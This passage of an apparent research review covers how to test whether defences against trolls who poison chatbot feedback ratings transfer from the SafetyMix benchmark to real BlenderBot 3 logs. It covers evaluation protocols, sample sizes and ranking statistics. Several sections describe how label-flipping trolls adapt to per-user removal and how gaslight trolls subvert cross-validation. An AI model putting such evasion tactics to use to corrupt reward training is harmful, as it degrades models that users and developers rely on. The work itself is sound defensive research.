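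$x$ describes what the user originally wanted to say, $z$ is what they post, $e$ is the direction of the trend, and $c$ is the penalty for changing the post. Without a filter, the user's best choice of $z$ is $x + e/(2c)$. With a filter, a user who would have gone past the limit stops exactly at it.

For example, if posts lie on a single scale, with $x = 2$, $e = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, the user would like to post at 7. If the filter blocks everything above 5, the user posts at 5 instead, for a payoff of 5 − 0.1 × 3² = 4.1, compared with 2 for the original message. Users with similar aims cluster just inside the limit.

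A troll facing per-user removal has a similar choice. In the ten-label model, a troll who flips 80% of labels gets an average of 1.3 false labels into the training set. One who flips only half gets 2.7 in, because the defence removes that troll much less often. Against per-example removal, the same cutback lowers the average from 1.6 to 1.0. So per-user removal lets in fewer false labels than per-example removal if trolls don't know about it, but more if they do. It still limits the damage, since a troll who flips 80% would get eight false labels in without a defence.

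How much trolls' adaptation to a defence matters depends on what they can observe. The users that Ahmadi and colleagues model know the filter's limit, and a blocked post is easy to notice. A troll can't see that a thumbs-up has been discarded, and would have to wait for the next version of the chatbot to see any effect. Casual trolls probably won't bother. People with money at stake, such as those who might rig a public leaderboard, have more reason to study the defence. Neither test on BlenderBot 3's logs could measure adaptation, because the researchers applied the defences after the users had finished.

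Sincere users may adapt too. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) review earlier work showing that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences when training combines everyone's judgements into one reward. Someone who prefers short answers, and knows that most people don't, might give a thumbs-down to every long answer, including the good ones. An and Du say it is an open problem how to design incentives, sampling and aggregation together so that such tactics don't work.

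### When wide gaps protect a ranking

With so many ways for a ranking to fail, it might seem useless to measure one on a benchmark. A reasonable reply is that a ranking can survive large changes if the gaps between the methods are wide. Suppose that moving to real data changes each method's error rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of $s$, independently of the others. Two methods that were $g$ points apart then keep their order with probability

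$$P(\text{same order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $s$ is three points, a gap of one point survives 59% of the time and a gap of eight points survives 97% of the time.

The full SafetyMix results allow a rough test, using ordinary training and the six defences, of whether wide gaps between methods keep their order more often than narrow ones. With standard trolls, 11 pairs of methods are at least eight points apart and nine are one to seven points apart. When these pairs are compared again using master, safe, unsafe and lazy trolls, the order stays the same in 40 of 44 comparisons (91%) for the wide gaps, but in only 23 of 36 (64%) for the narrow ones. The combined method had the lowest error rate against all four of these troll types, tied with per-example removal against lazy trolls.

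Gaslight trolls, however, reversed eight of the 11 wide gaps. The formula assumes that a change affects each method independently, but gaslighting distorts the cross-validation that most of the defences share and does not affect ordinary training. A wide gap therefore protects a ranking well against modest differences between planted and real users, but poorly against users who break the assumption that produced the gap.

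The gap between defences also has to be wide in the deployment itself. Soft PURR and per-example removal are the only defences whose order anyone has checked on both SafetyMix and real logs. Soft PURR led by four points against standard trolls and stayed ahead on BlenderBot 3, though that test measured only detection. The combined method's 19-point lead over ordinary training looks much more likely to hold. On the straight-line estimate, however, that lead would be only about one point if 5% of users were trolls, and a small difference in the users could reverse it.

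## How to design an evaluation that tests transfer

To test whether a ranking of defences transfers, researchers have to run the same defences on a benchmark and on real logs, and score the results on both against labels they trust. The protocol below is for a chatbot whose users rate its replies and whose developer trains a reward model on the ratings.

1. Choose the defences, the settings to try and the predicted ranking, and publish them before anyone scores the logs. SafetyMix gives a different ranking for each kind of troll, so a researcher who waits can pick the one that fits. Soft bootstrapping, for example, comes sixth of seven methods against standard trolls but second against safe trolls.
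2. Draw a random sample of users and keep everything they wrote and rated. A sample of suspicious conversations would contain too many trolls, and a sample of single messages would break up the records that per-user defences rely on.
3. Split the sample by user and by time. Train on the earlier months, then test on later replies to people who don't appear in the training data. Otherwise the model can score well just by having learned those people's habits, and a developer always has to apply old data to new users.
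4. Ask annotators to judge the test replies and a sample of the training ratings. The first set of labels measures the trained model, and the second shows which ratings a defence was right to discard.
5. Tune each defence using only the users' own ratings. A developer with raw logs has nothing else, and tuning on gold labels would favour defences with many settings to adjust.
6. Train a reward model with every defence, with ordinary training and with an oracle, about ten times each from different random starting points. Repeated runs show how much of a gap is luck.
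7. Score both the detection of wrong ratings and the accuracy of the reward model, because better detection doesn't always produce a better model.
8. Compare the reward models' ranking with the prediction, and report how much each defence gained over ordinary training.

Tuning on raw ratings works only if the errors in them are fairly random. If a fraction $e$ of ratings is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy $a$ agrees with the ratings at a rate of

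$$e + (1-2e)\,a$$

If 30% of ratings are wrong, models that are 80% and 82% accurate match the ratings 62.0% and 62.8% of the time. The better model still scores higher, though the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 0.8. But if many users make the same mistake, tuning will select the model that reproduces it.

Some developers can get a few trusted labels, so it makes sense to repeat the test with, say, 500 of them for tuning. The fair baseline is then ordinary training with the same 500 labels added to its training data. On BlenderBot 3, fewer than 2,000 labelled messages did as well as tens of thousands of cleaned ratings.

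Running the oracle on real logs is expensive because every training rating needs a gold label, so researchers may have to use a subset. They should also test two versions of the oracle, one that removes wrong ratings and one that corrects them. On SafetyMix, the error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers, and 8% when they included standard trolls and an oracle removed the bad data. Ju and colleagues attribute the rise to the loss of data. An oracle that corrects the labels would avoid that loss and show how much of the remaining error a defence could repair at most.

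Plain accuracy can also mislead. Crowdworkers judged 83% of BlenderBot 3's replies to be good, so a reward model that called every reply good would be right 83% of the time on a random sample. The same model would score 50% on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on good replies and the accuracy on bad ones. Ju and colleagues report using balanced accuracy on SafetyMix, and a test of transfer should use it on both the synthetic and the deployment data.

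### Gold labels for replies and for ratings

Annotators should first judge a reply without seeing the user's rating. They can then look at the rating and the rest of the conversation and decide whether the rating was right, sincere but mistaken, or probably dishonest. The later messages matter because an objection often makes sense only once the user has explained it.

Annotators may only be able to handle about three options reliably. When Liu and colleagues classified feedback in chatbot logs, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.74 with three categories and 0.60 with six.

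Mistakes in the gold labels shrink the measured gaps between methods, by the same formula as mistakes in the ratings. If three annotators are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. A true gap of 1.3 points then shows up as about 1.14 points, and the test needs about 30% more messages to detect it. Real annotators share some of their mistakes, so the effect could be larger.

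Xu and colleagues avoided many such mistakes by testing only on messages that three crowdworkers agreed on. However, this leaves out the disputed messages, where trolls and sincere dissenters are hardest to tell apart. It would be better to report one score for the unanimous messages and another for all messages.

Annotators should also read the full records of a sample of users and judge whether each one is a troll. If 3% of users are trolls, a sample of 500 would contain about 15, and the 95% interval for their share would run from 1.5% to 4.5%. That would rule out SafetyMix's 50%, but it wouldn't show whether the share is above 2.5%, the rough break-even point for the combined method on SafetyMix. Estimating the share to within half a percentage point would take about 4,500 users.

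### Tests on natural differences between training and test data

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built *WILDS* from ten datasets whose training and test data differ for natural reasons, such as test data from a new hospital, a new country or new users. They compared ordinary training with up to three methods designed to cope with such differences, and ordinary training scored highest on eight of the ten. The clear exception was detecting toxic comments, scored on the demographic group that the model served worst. All three methods beat ordinary training there, the best by 14 points.

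One of the datasets, Amazon-WILDS, resembles the chatbot problem. A model reads product reviews and predicts how many stars each reviewer gave, and no test reviewer appears in the training data. Koh and colleagues score the model on the reviewer at the 10th percentile, who gets worse predictions than nine-tenths of the others. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 71.9% on average but only 53.8% at the 10th percentile. The three special methods scored between 52.4% and 53.3% at the 10th percentile.

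A chatbot evaluation should also check accuracy for the worst-served users, but the 10th percentile of per-user accuracy can mislead when each user has only a few messages. If a model is 80% accurate for every user and each user has two test messages, chance alone puts the 10th percentile at 50%. Researchers could instead score groups of users with similar tastes or topics.

Koh and colleagues also warn that a low score on new data may only mean that the new data are harder. Where they can, they keep the test data fixed and change only the training data. To test transfer, researchers should likewise train one set of models on planted ratings and another on real ones, then test both on the same replies.

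Testing new users and later months both separately and together is also useful. In a satellite-image task, Koh and colleagues found a difference between regions only when the test images also came from later years. So two changes that seem harmless separately could still alter the ranking of defences when combined.

WILDS treats its labels as correct, so it doesn't test defences against wrong labels. AlleNoise, the collection of misfiled products, has real errors but no record of who made them. To compare per-user and per-example defences on real errors, a researcher would need a dataset that has both real errors and a record of which user made each one.

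### Planting labellers at measured rates

SafetyMix differs from real logs in so many ways that if a prediction failed, the researcher couldn't tell why. An intermediate design, semi-synthetic planting, can help to find the cause. The researcher keeps the real replies, the real users and the number of ratings each user gave, but replaces the ratings with gold labels. The researcher then corrupts those labels at the rates measured in the logs, both by adding honest users' mistakes and by turning the right share of users into trolls. As on SafetyMix, the researcher knows which labels are wrong and who the trolls are.

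Using the measured rates would by itself make the problem look very different from SafetyMix. Suppose there are 10,000 ratings, trolls supply 2.5% of them and reverse 80% of those, and annotators disagree with 30% of everyone else's ratings. Trolls then contribute 200 wrong ratings and other users about 2,900. A defence that removed all the trolls' wrong ratings and nothing else would remove only 6% of the errors. The ranking of defences would therefore depend mostly on how they treat honest disagreement.

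The next step is to run every defence on both the planted and the real ratings for the same replies, and compare the two rankings. If the rankings match, researchers can use planted ratings to study what would happen with more trolls or a different kind of troll. If they don't, the planted errors probably fall on the wrong replies, since the amounts of error are already about right.

Cluster-based noise, which Lim and colleagues designed for pictures, is one way to place errors more realistically. The method represents each picture by numbers that capture its content, then picks random points within each class. Every picture within a set radius of one of those points gets the label of the nearest other class. The researcher adjusts the number of points and the radius to reach the intended total error rate. A version for chatbots could reverse the ratings of groups of similar replies, such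 as confident answers to questions about medicines.

Researchers can also alter SafetyMix one step at a time until it resembles the logs. They might first reduce the share of trolls, then shorten the users' records, then let helpers make mistakes, and finally cluster those mistakes. If a step changes the ranking of the defences, the assumption altered in that step matters. The result may depend on the order of the steps, so it would be sensible to try more than one order.

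The gold labels used to set the rates should come from different users than those used to check the ranking. Otherwise the researcher would be fitting the planted data to the same labels used to check it. Planted data also can't fully reproduce real trolling, because real trolls choose what to write and react to the chatbot's replies.

### How many test messages it takes

On BlenderBot 3, per-user removal raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Suppose that is the true gain, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If they test the two models on separate sets of messages, each set needs

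$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

messages, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. This gives 7.85 × 0.303 / 0.013², or about 14,000 messages per model and 28,000 in all.

Testing both models on the same messages takes far fewer. A message that both models get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the difference between their scores. If $\psi$ is the share of messages that only one of the models gets right, the formula becomes approximately

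$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\psi}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

| Design | Messages that need gold labels |
|---|---|
| Separate messages for each model | 28,000 |
| Same messages, only one model right on 20% | 9,300 |
| Same messages, only one model right on 10% | 4,600 |
| Same messages, only one model right on 5% | 2,300 |

Two models trained on mostly the same ratings should agree on most messages, so a disagreement rate of 5% or 10% seems realistic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls paired comparison a "free" way to reduce uncertainty, because models tend to do poorly on the same questions.

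*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that many natural language processing experiments are too small to reliably detect the effects they look for. It estimated that two standard test sets, with about 1,700 and 1,800 items, could reliably detect only accuracy improvements of at least 1.6 and 1.0 points, respectively, over the best models of the time. Those models were over 90% accurate, so they rarely disagreed.

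The BlenderBot 3 test had at most 1,834 usable messages. If exactly one of the two models was right on 10% of them, the test had at most a 42% chance of detecting a true gain of 1.3 points, and only a 24% chance if half the messages were usable. Even with all 1,834, only a measured gain of about 1.4 points or more would have been significant, so any significant gain would have overstated a true gain of 1.3 points. Card and colleagues describe this problem as typical of small experiments.

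These calculations assume that messages are independent, but several messages from one person resemble each other. Miller gives a formula that allows for such clusters when two models answer the same questions:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(d_{ic}-\bar d)(d_{jc}-\bar d)}$$

Here $c$ is a user, $i$ and $j$ index that user's messages, $d$ is the difference between the two models' scores on a message, and $\bar d$ is the average of $d$. If the better model's advantage is concentrated in a few users, the products have a larger sum and the standard error grows. On a reading test, Miller found that treating questions about the same passage as a cluster tripled the standard error of a single model's score.

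Heavy users can greatly increase the number of messages a test needs. Suppose that 90 people contribute one rated message each, ten people contribute 30 each, and the differences for two messages from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. The test then needs about 3.2 times as many messages, or 15,000 instead of 4,600. Labelling at most two test messages per person removes nearly all of this increase. However, the score then gives heavy users less weight than they have in the chatbot's traffic, so researchers should say which weighting they want.

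Testing on more messages doesn't remove the random variation between training runs. If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point across runs, the gap between two methods trained once each has a standard deviation of 0.7 points from this source alone. Averaging ten runs of each method reduces that to 0.2 points.

### Comparing the two rankings

Six defences and ordinary training make seven methods to rank, or 21 pairs. The oracle serves as a ceiling and isn't ranked. If two rankings of seven methods were unrelated, there would be a 3.5% chance that four or fewer pairs were in a different order. Four such pairs give a Kendall's tau of 0.62, so tau has to be at least that high before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With only three methods, even a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

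A tau from a single test also needs an interval around it, which researchers can get by resampling:

1. Draw users at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original. Keep all the messages of each user drawn.
2. Pick one of the ten trained models for each method, also at random.
3. Score the methods on these messages, rank them, and calculate tau against the predicted ranking.
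4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the values form the interval.

Resampling by user matters for the same reason Miller's formula does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases, resampling whole questions instead of single wordings. It also cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

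When several methods are nearly equal, resampling keeps shuffling them, which pushes tau towards zero even if the rankings really agree. The best remedy is to decide beforehand how small a difference counts as a tie. One version of tau, called tau-b, then leaves tied pairs out of the count:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_1)(N-T_2)}}$$

$C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs on which the two rankings agree and disagree, $N$ is the total number of pairs, and $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied on the benchmark and on the logs. On SafetyMix, per-example flipping and per-user removal tie at 23% against standard trolls, so $T_1$ is 1. If, of the 21 pairs, three others tie on the logs, the rankings agree on 14, and they disagree on three, then tau-b is 11/√(20 × 18), or 0.58.

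Failing to find a difference between two methods doesn't show that they are tied, since the test may be too small to detect one. They can be called tied only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies inside the chosen margin. If two models are equally accurate, but on 10% of messages one is right and the other is wrong, it takes about 10,500 messages for an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is within one percentage point, and about 42,000 for half a point. A one-point margin is therefore more practical. Researchers can use the same approach to test whether a gain transfers, by setting a margin in advance and checking whether the gains on the benchmark and on the logs differ by less than that.

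Readers will also want to know which pairs of methods kept their order, because tau gives a trivial reversal the same weight as a disastrous one. If all the methods were equal, testing 21 pairs at a 5% significance level would still show about one difference by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can correct for this with Holm's method, which sets stricter thresholds for most pairs. The strictest is 0.05/21, or 0.24%, and a pair tested at that threshold needs nearly twice as many messages as one tested at 5%.

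A test on one chatbot gives only one ranking of the defences on real data, no matter how many messages it uses. Trolls differ between services, so a general claim about transfer needs tests on several deployments. Five moderately precise tests would support that claim better than one very precise test.

### What a defence costs honest users

Researchers should also test every defence on data without trolls, to measure the harm it does there. On SafetyMix, per-user removal did slight harm when all users were helpers, but soft PURR and soft bootstrapping did none. Researchers can build a similar test from real logs by replacing every rating in a subset with its gold label and keeping the users and their record lengths the same. A second version should put the honest mistakes back, because a defence can too easily recognise users who make none.

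Researchers can also use the gold labels to check whom a defence removes. They should report what shares of the removed people annotators judged to be trolls, careless, or sincere but unusual, and which topics and writing styles the defence removes most often. The average score won't show whether a defence gained one point of accuracy by discarding most people who write in a particular dialect.

Researchers can test the evaluation itself with two further checks. They can split the runs that used ordinary training into two groups, give the groups different names, and check that the analysis finds no difference between them. They can also plant many obvious trolls and check that the analysis detects a difference.

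### Retraining and live tests

Developers retrain their chatbots repeatedly, so a defence's mistakes can affect the model that judges the next batch of ratings. Ju and colleagues didn't study whether these errors would build up or correct themselves. Other work gives some reason for optimism about retraining in general. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) reports that a chatbot kept improving when it was retrained on feedback from earlier rounds of deployment. Crowdworkers also rated more of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good after each of its three rounds of training, but the later rounds used the model's own replies, scored by a reward model, with no new user feedback.

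Researchers can approximate repeated retraining by replaying old logs month by month. Each month's model helps to clean the next month's ratings, and annotators check a fresh sample each month. If a defence discards sincere dissenters, the replay should show its checking model gradually getting worse at predicting their ratings. Researchers can't use the replay to measure how people would have reacted to the different chatbots that each defence produces.

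To test whether a defence transfers to deployment, a company has to run an A/B test that randomly assigns users to one of two chatbots. It should assign people rather than conversations, so that nobody switches between the two. It should later train each chatbot only on its own group's ratings, because otherwise trolls in one group would affect the other group's chatbot.

Thumbs-up rates are a poor way to compare two defences. Users gave 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's replies a thumbs-up. Distinguishing a rate of 3.4% from one of 3.6% would take about 133,000 replies per chatbot, even if replies were independent. That is about 11,000 conversations at BlenderBot 3's average length, and Xu and colleagues had 957. Annotators could instead judge a random sample of replies without knowing which chatbot wrote them, which would be more efficient and would also catch flattery that users enjoy.

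A live test also exposes people to a chatbot that trolls may have corrupted. The company should screen the chatbot offline first, start with a small share of users, and decide in advance what would end the test. It shouldn't plant malicious ratings in the data for a public chatbot, since it can study the same question in a simulation without risk to anyone.

### Which logs could serve

The BlenderBot 3 logs are the best public starting point. They contain crowdworkers' verdicts on 9,637 user-rated replies and 6,207 unrated ones. Researchers can compare the ratings with the verdicts to find which ratings were wrong, and use the unrated replies to test how well a reward model scores ordinary replies.

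The labelled replies aren't a random sample, though. Crowdworkers judged all 2,272 replies that users had called inappropriate but only 2,965 of the 51,338 that users had liked. The replies called inappropriate make up 24% of the labelled ratings but only 2% of all ratings. Weighting each group by its true size corrects this and gives about the same precision as 6,800 randomly chosen replies. That is more than the 4,600 needed for a paired comparison, but training the oracle would use up some of the labelled replies.

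Per-user defences also need to know which ratings came from the same person. Researchers should first check Xu and colleagues' data card, which lists the details attached to each message. If those details don't link conversations by user, researchers could treat each conversation as a separate person, but this would put per-user defences at a disadvantage because rated conversations contain only two or three ratings.

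WildChat could provide a second deployment. Researchers have already grouped its conversations by user, and people used it for a wide range of tasks. But a language model would have to turn the users' messages into ratings, and it would introduce errors. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 of its conversations by hand, which is far too few, so a researcher would have to pay for several thousand new gold labels. LMSYS-Chat-1M has the same limitation.

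Companies own most recent logs, and privacy is a good reason not to publish them. Per-user defences need each person's full record, which is much more revealing than a single message, even without a name. Xu and colleagues removed identifying details before crowdworkers saw the conversations, and users could withhold any conversation from release. These measures protect people, but withholding leaves gaps in their records, and a troll's worst conversations may be among those missing.

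A company could run the test itself to avoid releasing its logs. Outside researchers would send in their defences and a predicted ranking, and the company would train the models on its own logs. An independent group would hold the gold labels and publish the scores. The company would have to agree to publication before seeing the results. It may not want to tell attackers which defence it uses, but it could test several defences without saying which one, if any, protects its own chatbot.
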